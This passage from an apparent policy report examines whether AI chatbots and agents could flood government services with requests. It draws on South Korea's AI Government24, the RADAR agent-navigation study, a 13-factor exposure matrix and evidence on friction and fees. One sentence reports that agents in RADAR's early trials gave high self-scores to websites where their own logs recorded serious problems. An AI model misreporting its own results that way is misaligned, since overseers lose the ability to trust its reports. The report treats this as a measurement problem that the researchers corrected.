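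Other data also suggest that people mostly want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and finds that about 18.7% of the political ones concern government services, compared with 4.8% for elections and voting. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Publicis Sapient, 21% of Australians said they used generative AI to find information about government services, as did 29% of daily AI users. In *RADAR* (2026), Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda cite the survey as a sign that people are starting to approach government through chatbots instead of official portals.

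### From conversations to submissions

None of these figures measures how many extra requests reach an office. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a benefit and 300 of them then apply. If 250 of those would have applied anyway, the chatbot has led to 50 new claims. If another 20 people would have applied but don't, because the chatbot correctly tells them they don't qualify, the office receives 30 extra claims overall. If only 100 of the 300 would have applied anyway, and the same 20 drop out, it receives 180. The usage data would be the same in both cases, and wouldn't show whether the claims had become longer or shorter.

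A small share of a chatbot's requests can still be a large number for a government. Gemini's app has more than 900 million monthly users. If each sent only ten requests a month, 1% of those requests would be 90 million a month worldwide. To learn what happens after these conversations, researchers would have to link them to applications, or ask applicants whether they used AI and what they would have done without it.

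South Korea's government can see a little more of how people use AI with its services because it runs the AI service itself. In March 2026 the interior ministry began a pilot of AI Government24, which adds AI search to the portal where people request certificates and find benefits. By 20 June the ministry had counted 28.48 million users and 30.46 million queries, according to 김 (Kim), in *12월부터 'AI정부24'로 대화형 민원서류 발급…"프롬프트 공격 대응도 강화"*. That is barely more than one query per user, so the ministry may be counting visits rather than individual people.

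김 (Kim), in *주민등록등본 등 AI로 신청부터 발급까지...연말부터 '대화형 민원서류 발급' 도입*, reports that the AI made 21.10 million recommendations, of which 11.58 million (54.9%) led to an application. The most popular services were certificates and passport or immigration matters. The ministry's figures can't show whether the AI increased applications, because they don't include a comparison with applications before the pilot. Keywords, typically the name of a document, made up 93% of the queries, and someone who types the name of a certificate into a government portal has probably already decided to get one.

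In the other 7%, about 2.1 million queries, people described their needs in ordinary sentences. One wrote that they were 70, lived alone and wanted to know what the government offered. The AI suggested a care service and a jobs programme for older people. An application that follows such an answer is much more likely to be new, but the ministry gives only one conversion rate for all queries.

In 18.7% of cases, users gave up while waiting for the AI's answer, and those who wanted a particular document often left if nothing appeared within six seconds.

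A reporter's test for Dong-Ilbo's *“이사할 때 필요한 서류 알려줘” 정부24, AI로 얼마나 편해졌을까* (2026) found that Government24's AI could increase demand for some services and fail to mention others. When asked which documents a person needs when moving house, it also suggested forwarding mail and changing the address for tax papers. When asked about childbirth in one district of Seoul, it listed two services but left out national benefits such as the parental allowance.

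The ministry planned to let people get some documents from December 2026 by chatting with the AI and proving their identity, without filling in a form. In September, *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year* (Han, 2026) reported that the government was also preparing a free service with SK, Kakao and KT to handle bookings, applications and payments. These projects could save people far more effort than a chatbot that gives advice. They may still add little work for officials if most requests are for documents that software can issue from existing records.

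### What agents can reach

AI Government24 operates inside the government's own portal, while private agents must access government portals from outside. The RADAR study, led by World Bank researchers, tested how well agents can do this in 166 countries.

Jordan and colleagues first had four language models answer ordinary questions about 20 services, such as how to renew an identity card. Other models scored the answers for detail and official sources, but didn't check whether they were true. The researchers then had agents look for the official website and try to obtain a birth certificate, stopping where the site required a login or other personal credentials. Some agents read each page's code, while others looked at screenshots and operated a browser through OpenClaw, the program Loosemore used for his council tax test.

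Countries scored an average of 2.37 points higher on a ten-point scale for the chatbots' answers than for the agents' navigation, and every country scored higher for answers. The exact size of the gap means little because the two tests used different tasks and scoring rules, but some differences are large. Saudi Arabia, for example, scored 8.73 for answers and 3.61 for navigation.

The agents assigned the navigation scores themselves, and in early trials they gave nines and tens to websites where their own logs recorded serious problems. In response, the researchers required more evidence for each score and had another model audit the logs. All the page-reading agents connected from the United States, so a site that blocks foreign visitors could look worse to them than to a resident.

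The 12 countries in GovAI's search all rank in the top 51 overall, with Britain fifth, so inaccessible public web pages probably don't explain why autonomous navigation is not yet evident in GovAI's cases. Logins, lack of interest or the difficulty of detecting agents seem more likely explanations. RADAR can't be used to tell which, because its test stops before the agent actions that a surge of applications depends on.

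A government can't infer its exposure from its reputation for digital services. The United Nations' index of digital government explains 69% of the variation between countries in chatbot scores, but only 24% for agents that read code and 27% for agents that use screenshots. Jordan and colleagues stress that a low score may reflect sensible security. A site that stops an unauthorised agent from filing 10,000 forms will look inaccessible in their test.

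These scores probably understate what agents can do now, because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The chatbot tests ran in March 2026 and the screenshot tests in April and May. The same caution applies to OSWorld2.0, a general test of computer use that Jordan and colleagues cite. In mid-2026, the best agent completed about a fifth of that test's long tasks.

### What agents write

For some government requests, the content of the submission matters more than getting through a website. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' suggestions for changing proposed American regulations with real public comments. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched points people had made. The models' comments tended to be broader, with fewer specific details, citations and personal experiences than people's. Most models agreed with government views most often and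 with labour unions least often.

The test was unlike ordinary use because the models weren't writing about a real person's grievance. A chatbot should produce a more specific comment for a fisherman who explains how a quota would affect his boat than it would if asked for general feedback. Still, the result suggests that a comment generated with almost no human input may be less likely to change a rule, even if an agency has to process it.

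Even low-quality comments can take up a lot of staff time, and people could already produce them in bulk before chatbots. The dataset contains 42.3 million comments from ten years of rulemaking. About 25 million were submitted in a single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, many using templates supplied by campaigns.

### Loosemore's unfinished appeal

Loosemore's council tax test combines research, writing and navigation in one task, but he stopped his agent after it compared his band with his neighbours'. By his account in Computer Weekly, it would next have taken floor areas from the government's energy certificate database, measured neighbours' extensions on Ordnance Survey maps, downloaded past sale prices from the Land Registry and looked up bedroom counts on property websites. The appeal would then have gone to the Valuation Office Agency.

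Each step seems plausible for a current agent, but council tax bands in England depend on what a home would have sold for on 1 April 1991, and the Land Registry's public price data start in 1995. A good agent might notice this and look for older sales or compare similar homes instead, but a careless one could submit a confidently worded appeal based on the wrong prices, which an official would have to read and reject.

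The test also involved only one house and one attempt, and the 12p cost is Loosemore's estimate for a run he never finished. The test is good evidence that an agent can alert someone to a possible appeal, which lowers what GovAI calls the learning cost, but it doesn't show that the agent could file a sound appeal.

### The 13 factors

Loosemore thinks the friction has disappeared from every other public service too. Schmitz and colleagues expect the risk to vary between services, and provide a matrix of 13 factors for assessing each one, five on the likelihood of flooding and eight on its severity.

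Flooding becomes more likely as agents become more capable and more people can use them. A service is more exposed if agents can easily use its interface, if successful applicants gain a lot, and if requests have so far taken a lot of effort. A difficult process may have discouraged many people who would apply if it were easy. A strict limit on requests reduces the risk.

Severity depends partly on how efficiently and flexibly the service can handle a surge, which factors 6 to 9 cover. Structured data and digital identity can help here by letting software deal with routine cases. The remaining factors limit the government's options or raise the cost of the surge:

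- rigid budgets and entitlement rules (10);
- legal duties to process each request in a certain way (11);
- budgets that assume many entitled people won't apply (12);
- high costs after a request succeeds, such as a benefit payment or a court case (13).

A service can score high on one half of the matrix and low on the other. For example, voluntary tax returns take effort and may bring a refund, but extra returns do little operational damage if software can process them.

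Schmitz and colleagues nevertheless count tax returns among the lucrative but complicated services they consider most exposed. They base this view on their more severe cases, including German social court claims, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands. In these cases, a successful request was worth money to the applicant or forced officials to do legally required work.

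This is plausible, but complexity matters only if AI can reduce it. American patent suits are complicated and can be very valuable, yet self-representation in intellectual property cases barely changed after ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern may reflect which surges officials notice and report.

### Rating the council tax challenge

Council tax is a useful test of the matrix because a challenge can save money and takes some specialist knowledge. The Dutch objections are a fairly close precedent. The ratings below are provisional and apply to England.

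| Factor | Provisional rating of risk | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agent capability | High for comparing bands, uncertain for a full challenge | Complete trials on a copy of the form, using homes with known correct bands |
| 2. Access to agents | High for drafting, lower for autonomous filing | A survey of which households use each kind of tool |
| 3. Ease of using the interface | Probably high | Tests of logins, uploads and blocks on automated visitors |
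| 4. Effort that has held back demand | High, but legal limits reduce it | The number of doubtful bands that nobody has challenged, and how many households still have the right to do so |
| 5. Gain from success | Moderate | Success rates, annual savings and refunds |
| 6–9. Capacity to handle a surge | Unknown | Staff hours per challenge, backlogs and the share of cases that software can help decide |
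| 10. Rigid budgets and rules | High | A legal review of what officials could change without legislation |
| 11. Required processing | High for formal challenges, lower for informal ones | Counts and staff time for each type |
| 12. Budgets that assume few challenges | Unknown | Councils' revenue forecasts and an estimate of how many bands are too high |
| 13. Cost after success | Modest per home, but lasting | Refunds and lost revenue per successful challenge |

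The time limit on challenging a council tax band could affect the likelihood of a flood of challenges more than any improvement in AI. People generally have a formal right to challenge their band only in their first six months as the taxpayer for a home, with exceptions for certain changes to the property or area. After that, they can still ask for a review, but they have to provide evidence that the band is wrong. An agent could make the review request easy to write, but the person still wouldn't have a right to a formal decision.

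The possible gain also adds up over several years. Households in band C pay eight-ninths of the band D rate, so moving from band D to band C saves £250 a year on a £2,250 bill. Someone with a one-in-five chance of moving down who expects to stay for five years would gain £250 on average, before any refund for past years, which would already justify an evening's work for many people.

If few people challenge their band despite this, writing the appeal may not be the main obstacle. People may not know that their band looks high, or they may fear that a review will raise it, which can happen. An agent that checks the neighbours' bands deals with the first problem. It can reduce the second by warning people with weak cases, though an overconfident agent would encourage them to challenge. To rate factors 4 and 5 properly, researchers would need to ask people in doubtful bands why they haven't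 challenged them.

The severity ratings are less certain because they depend on two sets of public bodies. Valuation staff have to examine the evidence, and a formal challenger can appeal their decision to an independent tribunal. A surge of challenges would burden the valuation staff even if most were weak, and local councils would lose revenue from any that succeeded. Neither body can reduce what a successful household saves, because national law sets the bands.

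How long a surge lasts also matters, because a service may be able to handle a temporary surge with overtime but need more permanent staff for a lasting one. The matrix has no separate factor for this. Most households would have little reason to challenge again after a careful decision about their home, so a wave of challenges might use up much of the hidden demand. Benefit claims and court disputes, however, can keep arising as people lose jobs, fall ill or receive new decisions.

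The challenge seems fairly likely to attract more requests, but nobody could rate the severity without the valuation office's workload data. The likelihood rating would be considerably lower if most people with doubtful bands had missed the deadline for a formal challenge.

### Whether the matrix predicts anything

Schmitz and colleagues derived the factors mainly from theory and earlier surges. They illustrate the matrix with three services but don't place their 84 cases in it. Nobody has tested whether services rated as highly exposed experience more flooding. They recommend testing this within a single country, where laws and administrative traditions vary less.

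Rating the 84 cases wouldn't be enough to test the matrix, because the dataset has no comparison group of services without a surge. Even if 70 of the cases involved complicated forms and valuable claims, those features might be just as common among unaffected services. Raters would also know that a surge had been reported, which could influence their judgement of how exposed each service looked beforehand.

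It is also unclear how to combine the factors. The matrix shows whether each one raises or lowers the risk, but not by how much. Adding up the scores could be misleading, because if a service accepts requests only in person, an agent can't submit them, however valuable they are. But scoring the whole service zero would also be wrong, because an agent can still tell people about it and prepare their papers.

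A government could test the matrix while using it to audit its services. Two officials could independently rate 50 services, without seeing recent volumes, and publish the ratings. Two years later, researchers could compare changes in requests and staff time per request between the highest-rated and lowest-rated services, allowing for changes in policy and in the number of eligible people. The comparison should include services whose officials never mentioned AI.

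## Experiments on who is deterred when applying is hard

Schmitz and colleagues' main objection to friction is that it deters vulnerable people most. They take this claim from earlier work by Peeters and Widlak and don't test it themselves. Economists have tested similar ideas in three American programmes and one Indonesian one, and their results seem to conflict.

Some of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: how many entitled people give up, whether they are the neediest, and whether society as a whole gains. A hurdle can turn away thousands of entitled people and still leave a group of recipients that is poorer on average.

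### How many entitled people give up

In the American studies, small hurdles left many entitled people without benefits. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of 118 local Social Security Administration offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. These offices don't make the medical decisions, so a closure makes applying harder without changing who qualifies. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs at least two years later.

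Applications fell by 10%, and the number of people who went on to receive benefits fell by 16%. For each zip code, that meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per quarter. About four in five of the missing applicants would therefore have succeeded, compared with a little over half of applicants in general. (Some of the missing recipients may instead have applied without help and described their conditions badly, which Deshpande and Li cannot rule out.)

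The added inconvenience looks modest, since the average wait at an office grew by five minutes and the drive there by ten. If a closure added 15 hours to the work of applying, people behaved as if each hour cost them about $100, far more than most of them could earn in an hour.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, made applying easier instead. Their trial covered about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They probably qualified for food stamps but didn't receive them. Some got a letter telling them so, with a state phone number to call. Others got an almost identical letter with the number of Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit organisation whose staff filled in the application over the phone and helped to collect the documents. The rest got nothing. Enrolment after nine months was:

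- 6% without a letter;
- 11% with a letter;
- 18% with a letter and help.

About 30% of people called, regardless of which number they were given, but 45% of callers enrolled with help, compared with 23% without it. Officials rejected about a quarter of applications in every group, so help seems to have worked mainly by getting people to apply.

*Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) describes a trial in which an even smaller hurdle mattered. The researchers and the American tax authority wrote to 35,050 Californians who appeared to qualify for a tax credit for low earners but had neither claimed it on their tax return nor answered a first reminder. To claim the credit, recipients only had to complete a short worksheet, sign it and return it in a stamped envelope.

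When the letter contained a dense notice and a longer worksheet, 14% claimed. A cleaner notice and a shorter worksheet raised this to 23%, and showing the possible payment in the headline raised it to 31%. The longer worksheet's extra questions covered conditions that everyone in the sample already met. Adding a flyer explaining the credit lowered the response by about four percentage points. The authority refused only about 1% of the people it wrote to, so the simpler letters brought in very few invalid claims.

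These people had already passed up two chances to claim, and the average payment was $511, compared with $2,185 for people who normally receive the credit. The exact percentages may not apply to larger benefits or to people hearing about a benefit for the first time.

### Whether they are the neediest

The office closures deterred disadvantaged people most by some measures. Applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. They fell by 11% among people who had earned less than $5,000 a year before applying, and by 4% among those who had earned more than $25,000. But the pattern by severity of disability is less simple:

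| Severity | What happened to such applications | Fall in applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Refused | 5% |
| Medium | Refused at first, accepted on appeal | 34% |
| High | Accepted at first, with improvement possible | 17% |
| Very high | Accepted at first, with no improvement expected | 3% |

The most severely disabled people mostly kept applying, but so did people who would be refused. Deshpande and Li found that those who would be refused were especially likely to have had little or no income in the previous two years, which may explain why they still applied.

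Complicated paperwork also deterred poorer people more in the tax-credit trial. Among filers with dependants, the simpler notice raised the response rate by 8.4 percentage points for those below the median income and by 3.6 points for those above it. Among filers without dependants, who were nearly all very poor, income made little difference.

The food-stamp trial appears to show the opposite. Poorer households get larger payments, so the payment is a rough measure of need. Enrollees received an average of $146 a month in the group without a letter, $115 in the group with one, and $101 in the group that was also offered help. The people who enrolled because of the letters were also healthier, and more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language.

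Needier people made up a smaller share of enrollees when help was offered, but more than twice as many of them enrolled. About 47 of every 1,000 people who got no letter enrolled for more than the minimum payment of $16 a month, compared with about 111 of every 1,000 who got a letter and an offer of help.

Many people who could have used the money still didn't call after getting a letter. The 70% who never called had average medical spending of $13,656 in the year before the trial, compared with $7,316 for callers. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo predicted that the non-callers would also qualify for slightly larger payments.

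In Indonesia, a cash programme for poor families reached poorer people when they had to apply for it. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports a village-level trial of this requirement. In some villages, officials visited households and automatically enrolled those that passed a test based on their assets. In others, people had to apply before taking the same test. According to a summary of an early version of the results on the blog Roving Bandit (2012), recipients in the villages with applications consumed 13% less per person than recipients in the other villages, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money.

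The extra step helped the poorest get in, probably because the home visits missed some poor households, which could put themselves forward once applications were open. If officials had visited every household and tested it accurately, requiring an application could only have kept people out. The result therefore supports inviting people to apply when the alternative is an incomplete search by officials. It doesn't support making applications ever harder, since Alatas and colleagues also tried making people travel further to apply, and this didn't improve targeting.

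### Why the results differ

One reason is that some hurdles take time and others take mental effort. Richer people usually lose more income by giving up a morning's work to visit an office, though the lost income may still hurt a poor person more, as Alatas and colleagues point out in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*. A confusing form is hardest for people with little schooling, poor health or a weak command of the language. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the standard theory of ordeals can predict worse targeting if applying takes mental effort instead of time.

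Removing help also affects different people than offering it does. Closing an office hurts people who would have relied on it, while a letter helps people who open it, believe it and call. So the food-stamp trial doesn't show that ending existing help would mainly hurt the better off.

Whether requiring an application helps also depends on the alternative. In Indonesia, automatic enrolment could let in better-off households that passed an imperfect asset test, so requiring applications helped by keeping some of them out. In the tax-credit trial, the authority had already identified people who appeared to qualify, so a confusing letter mostly kept money from people who were owed it.

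"Needy" means different things in these studies. Everyone in the food-stamp trial was poor enough for Medicaid, so even the less needy enrollees were poor by most standards. Deshpande and Li could also compare health, education and past earnings, which don't all identify the same people as needy.

GovAI's equity claim is thus well supported for confusing paperwork and the loss of in-person help in the United States, but it is too broad as a general rule about friction. The evidence is firmer for the simpler claim that friction turns away many eligible people. None of the four studies tested a fee.

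### Whether society gains

Deshpande and Li estimate that one office closure imposed costs of about $12.8 million a year, mostly because deserving people went without benefits. These costs were 5.4 times the estimated gains of about $2.4 million, which came mostly from the agency having fewer applications to process.

That calculation counts everyone the agency eventually accepted as deserving. If people who won only on appeal are excluded, the ratio falls to 1.5. If only the most severely disabled count as deserving, the closures did more good than harm, because hardly any of them stopped applying. All three calculations use the same effect on applications, but they reach different results because they rest on different judgements about who ought to receive support.

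It is also hard to say how much a new recipient gains. Suppose someone correctly judges that a benefit is almost worth the trouble of applying. A slightly easier application may lead them to apply, but they end up barely better off, while the government pays the full benefit and the cost of processing the claim. The gain is much larger if people had been underestimating what they would get.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo argue that people underestimate their chance of success. An application for food stamps takes about five hours, which the researchers value at roughly $75. For a poorer applicant, the expected payments over three years are about $4,800, after allowing for the chance of rejection. If time were the only deterrent, someone would decide against applying only if they thought their chance of success was below 2%. The real chance was about 75%.

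On these assumptions, each dollar of public spending produced by the information letters was worth about 89 cents to recipients overall, 93 cents to those with larger payments and 52 cents to those on the minimum. A value below a dollar is normal for a programme that redistributes money, and doesn't by itself make the programme a bad idea. But people may also stay away out of shame or dread, and they gain less from enrolling if misinformation explains less of why they stay away.

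In *Targeting the poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues found that open applications in Indonesia could reach poorer people and save the state money, because they cost less to administer than the usual asset testing. Applicants bore some of the remaining burden by spending time applying.

The American estimates may make a surge of AI-assisted requests look better than it would be, because the food-stamp and tax-credit trials contacted only people who seemed likely to qualify, whereas a chatbot will help almost anyone apply. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo warn that a campaign producing many applications but few enrolments would fail a simple cost-benefit test. Deshpande and Li estimate that each disability application costs about $1,800 to process, so encouraging hopeless ones could be expensive.

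### When an AI system does the paperwork

All four studies examined people who did the paperwork by hand or with human help, so their results may not carry over to AI. Pennsylvania's phone line is probably the closest comparison. A free chatbot can offer similar help at any hour, but users still have to start the conversation, and most people in the Pennsylvania study never called. Free chatbots could likewise help many people whom difficult applications used to exclude, but still miss many of those in greatest need.

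Offering free help can have a small effect even when the help is useful. The American Bar Foundation (2022) describes a large field experiment in which letters about free tax preparation raised filing only modestly, although many of the new filers claimed tax credits.

Chatbots might do more for people who are confused by official letters, since they can summarise or translate them. Bhargava and Manoli estimate that the response rate to their letters would have been 25% instead of 22% without language barriers. Their survey suggests that complicated notices discourage people largely by losing their attention, and someone who has put a letter aside won't ask a chatbot to explain it. An agent that searched for benefits unprompted could avoid this problem, but somebody would first have to set it up and give it the right information.

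The Indonesian result might disappear if agents could submit the applications. Better-off households would no longer have to give up their time, so they would have less reason to stay away, and the programme would rely more on its asset test to exclude them. If people still had to apply in person, an agent could explain the programme to them, but they would have to make the trip themselves.

The office closures also suggest that doing nothing about a surge in requests could hurt vulnerable people. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices and only 4% to longer drives. In areas where the nearest office stayed open but took on displaced applicants, the number of people receiving benefits still fell by 9%. A surge of AI-assisted requests could create similar congestion and drive away people who need to speak to staff.

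### Unequal access to AI help

People can use a basic chatbot for free, but Schmitz and colleagues note that the most capable agents are paid services. If only those agents can complete a whole application, wealthier people may benefit first. Skill could also matter, because users have to give the system the right facts and notice its mistakes.

The office closures are a small precedent from before chatbots. Online applications rose by 14%, mostly because of high school graduates. Adult applications for the low-income disability benefit fell by 14%, while those for the insurance benefit, which people could claim online, fell by 7%. People claiming the insurance benefit also tended to be better off, so the online form explains at most part of the difference. Still, a digital alternative seems to have been less useful to the people who had depended most on the office.

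Recent evidence on who uses AI for official tasks is thin and doesn't clearly favour either side. Cohen-Sasson found that American federal court complaints with signs of AI writing were concentrated in particular circuits. Women filed a slightly higher share of these complaints than of others, judging by plaintiffs' names, but the difference could be due to chance.

The share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers fell, which suggests that the wider surge wasn't concentrated among the poorest. Liang and colleagues found somewhat more AI use in consumer complaints from areas with fewer graduates. Neither finding shows which individuals used AI, and people applying for benefits may differ from those suing in federal court or complaining about a bank.

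If access to AI remains unequal, extra paperwork could be a particularly bad response to flooding. If a form takes four hours by hand but 20 minutes with an AI system, an agency that doubles the work to discourage requests would add four hours for people without AI and 20 minutes for AI users. This would mostly deter people who weren't contributing to the surge. A compulsory appointment would take AI users as long as everyone else, but it would still be hardest for people who are ill, live far away or can't take time off work.

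## What fees, limits and closed channels have done

A fee can strongly affect demand, as it did at Britain's employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers. The tribunals were free to use until July 2013, when the government began charging individual claimants £390 for a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for a more complicated one, such as unfair dismissal. Claims fell by 66–70%, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the judgment that ended the fees.

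Schmitz and colleagues describe friction as fast to deploy and "proven to work". The tribunal fees clearly reduced demand. The Ministry of Justice estimated that a stronger economy would have cut individual claims by only about 8%, though compulsory conciliation, introduced in 2014, may also have diverted some disputes. Officials had assumed that every £100 of fees would reduce demand by 1% to 5%. Even at 5%, claims with a £390 fee would have fallen by only about 20%. They actually fell more than claims with a £1,200 fee.

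But ministers took two and a half years to start charging the fees after announcing the plan in January 2011, even though the law already gave them the power to set tribunal fees.

### Which claims disappeared

One aim of the fees was to discourage weak claims, but the share of claims that succeeded fell after the fees came in. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead.

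Low-value claims fell the most. In 2012/13, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below £3,000. By 2015/16, 8% did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760.

In the submission model, a fee adds the same amount to everyone's *C*, which people compare with *p* × *V*. Because *p* × *V* can be low when a claim is small as well as when it is weak, a fee can deter a strong claim and let a weaker one through. A worker with an 80% chance of recovering £450 in wages can expect £360, which is less than the £390 fee. A worker with a 10% chance of winning £30,000 can expect £3,000, so even a £1,200 fee is worth paying.

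Tribunals could order a losing employer to refund the fee, which should have protected strong claims. If refunds were reliable, the wage claim would be worth 80% of £840, or £672. But only about half of successful claimants received their full award, and around a third received nothing. If the worker has only a 50% chance of collecting after a win, the claim is worth £336, and the fee still deters the worker from bringing it.

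The government also offered discounts to people on low incomes, much as Wolf proposes legal aid for Hesse. Officials expected 77% of claimants to get a full or partial discount, but by 2016 only about 29% did. People with £3,000 in savings got no discount, and a recent redundancy payment counted as savings. Ministers could waive fees in exceptional cases, but did so only 31 times in a year with 86,130 claims.

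The fees did not encourage settlements either. The conciliation service settled 33% of tribunal claims before the fees and 31% in 2015/16, and some employers apparently delayed negotiating to see whether the worker would pay the fee.

### Why the court struck the fees down

In the UK Supreme Court's main judgment, Lord Reed accepted that fees can legitimately help pay for the courts and deter frivolous cases. But the law under which ministers set the fees did not authorise ministers to keep people out of the tribunals, so the fees were unlawful if they created a real risk of doing so.

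The government pointed out that nobody had testified to being unable to afford a claim. Reed answered that the court didn't need such testimony, because claims had fallen so sharply, and for so long, that a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable.

The government also argued that people could save up. In one example before the court, a couple who both worked full-time on the minimum wage and had two children would have had to stop spending on things like clothes and outings for about a month. Reed held that a fee is not affordable if people on low to middle incomes must give up ordinary spending to pay it. He added that even an affordable fee can block access to justice by making a claim pointless, because few sensible people would risk £390 to recover £500.

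This reasoning is awkward for any government that wants to use fees against flooding. The sharp fall in claims showed that the fees reduced demand, but it was also some of the best evidence that they were illegal.

The court might have upheld a lower fee. Reed contrasted the tribunal fees with those for small claims in the county courts, which started at £50 and rose with the value of the claim. The ruling doesn't bind German courts, but Ford, in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*, argues that it matters for any system that relies on individuals to enforce their employment or social rights. Germany's social courts fit that description. Ford, a barrister, had appeared in the case for the equality commission, which opposed the fees.

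### Australia's abandoned fee

In September 2025 Australia's government introduced a bill to allow a much smaller fee for freedom-of-information requests, probably around A$50. The bill would also have banned anonymous requests and let agencies refuse any request likely to take more than 40 hours to process.

Ministers blamed AI. The health minister, Mark Butler, said anonymous requests were inundating the government and that many were surely "AI or bot-generated", as Region (2025) reported. In *Questions without notice*, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said an "automated generator" had sent eSafety, the online safety regulator, nearly 600 requests, which took a whole team away from its work for more than three months.

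The strain on eSafety seems to have been real, but AI probably didn't cause it. Startup Daily's *Why Albanese government claims that AI is behind a surge in FOI* (2025) traced the requests to a web form for people who wanted to know what eSafety held about them. A co-founder of the Free Speech Union of Australia, which ran the form, said it used no AI. eSafety acknowledges in its documents that the applicants were real people.

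The proposed fee would probably not have applied to these requests. The bill exempted people asking for their own personal information, which is what most users of the form seem to have wanted.

Other agencies offered little evidence of bots. The Nightly's *AFP finds no evidence of AI bots exploiting FOI system* reports that the federal police had detected no AI-generated requests to their own force, and that Home Affairs and Services Australia could give a Senate inquiry no examples. Rintoul's *Attorney-General's department unable to produce evidence to 'AI bots' claims* reports that officials from the attorney-general's own department couldn't support the claim about bots either.

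The department also made a more modest argument, reported in the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter of the inquiry's report. Its officials said some agencies were receiving requests written with AI, which were often long and so unclear that staff had to go back to the applicant several times. That is plausible, and agencies have no duty to record AI use, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that it was rare. But the officials also cited the wave of requests to American election offices around the 2020 election to show what AI tools can do, whereas GovAI uses it as an example from before such tools.

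This weakens GovAI's Australian case. Schmitz and colleagues classify the requests as purely quantitative flooding, but the department's best evidence was about their length and clarity. Requests rose by 25% in 2024–25, to 43,456, but nobody has shown how much of the increase was due to AI.

The fee could not have paid for much of the work. Agencies received 34,706 requests in 2023–24, according to the Parliament of Australia, and spent A$86.2 million on the system, or about A$2,500 per request. A fee of A$50 would cover 2% of that. About 74% of requests were for personal information, and most of those would have been exempt. The fee could therefore have eased the burden on agencies only by discouraging people from making requests.

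Critics told the inquiry that the A$50 fee would discourage the wrong people. It is trivial for a foreign government or a large company, but a freelance journalist may need dozens of requests for one investigation. The bill required waivers for financial hardship, but critics warned that these can be hard to get and that applying for one is another burden.

One objection to the 40-hour limit was that an agency with badly organised records takes longer to find documents, so it could refuse more requests than a well-run one. The average request in 2023–24 already took about 29 hours.

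The lower house passed the bill in November 2025, but the government lacked the votes in the Senate and dropped it on 5 March 2026. The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, said the government still planned to bring back reforms, according to InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026).

### Charging the firms that file claims

Dutch municipalities value every home each year for tax purposes, and owners can object. "No-cure-no-pay" firms offered to file objections for free. If an objection succeeded, the municipality had to contribute to the owner's costs, and the firm kept that money.

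A law in force since January 2024 reduced these payments and sent them to the owner instead of the firm, two changes that the government explains in the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2023), a document for the Dutch lower house. Owners could still object without paying a fee. The figures below, from the Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), the regulator's annual report, show the position each spring:

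| Year | Homes under objection | Through no-cure-no-pay firms | Other objections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 595,000 | 265,000 | 330,000 |
| 2024 | 325,000 | 169,000 | 156,000 |
| 2025 | 285,000 | 152,000 | 133,000 |
| 2026 | 220,000 | 36,000 | 184,000 |

The law probably explains only part of the first drop, because between half and two-thirds of it came from people who weren't using these firms. The range is wide because published figures for the firms' objections in 2023 differ. The valuations sent out in 2023 reflected a steep rise in house prices, which had probably prompted unusually many objections.

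The figures for 2026 are better evidence. Valuations rose by 10.6% on average, which should have produced more objections, yet the firms' objections fell by 76% in a year. The Waarderingskamer credits the reforms and notes that the firms had almost stopped advertising. It isn't clear why this took two years, but the firms may have been waiting for the courts. According to *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2026), a challenge to the law reached the Dutch supreme court, where an advocate-general, who advises the judges, supported the legislature's choices.

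Unlike the British tribunal fees, this reform mainly removed weaker cases. Municipalities upheld 21.3% of the firms' objections about homes and 41.8% of the others, according to the Waarderingskamer's *Rapport onderzoek afhandeling bezwaren no cure no pay WOZ 2024*. The reform probably removed some justified objections too. If the 116,000 objections that disappeared between 2025 and 2026 had succeeded at the firms' usual rate, municipalities would have upheld about 25,000 of them. Some of the owners affected may have objected themselves instead, since other objections rose by 51,000.

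The regulator sees no loss of legal protection, because most municipalities are easy to contact and many correct mistakes informally. Part of its evidence is that people weren't complaining in the media about access, which is weak evidence about owners who never realised their valuation was wrong.

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between financial companies and their customers. Since April 2025, it has charged claims companies and law firms £250 for each case they bring for customers after their first ten in a year, and it refunds £175 if the customer wins. Customers who complain for themselves pay nothing. The fee's effect on the number of cases is hard to isolate, because many of these firms' cases concerned car loans and depended on court rulings about commission.

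### Why it matters who pays

Suppose a claims company takes 30% of a £1,500 payout, so it earns £450 if the customer wins. Leaving aside its other costs, it breaks even under the ombudsman's charge when

450 × *p* = 250 − 175 × *p*

which gives a *p* of 40%. The company would turn down anything weaker. Without the refund it would need a 56% chance, so the refund keeps some fairly good cases alive.

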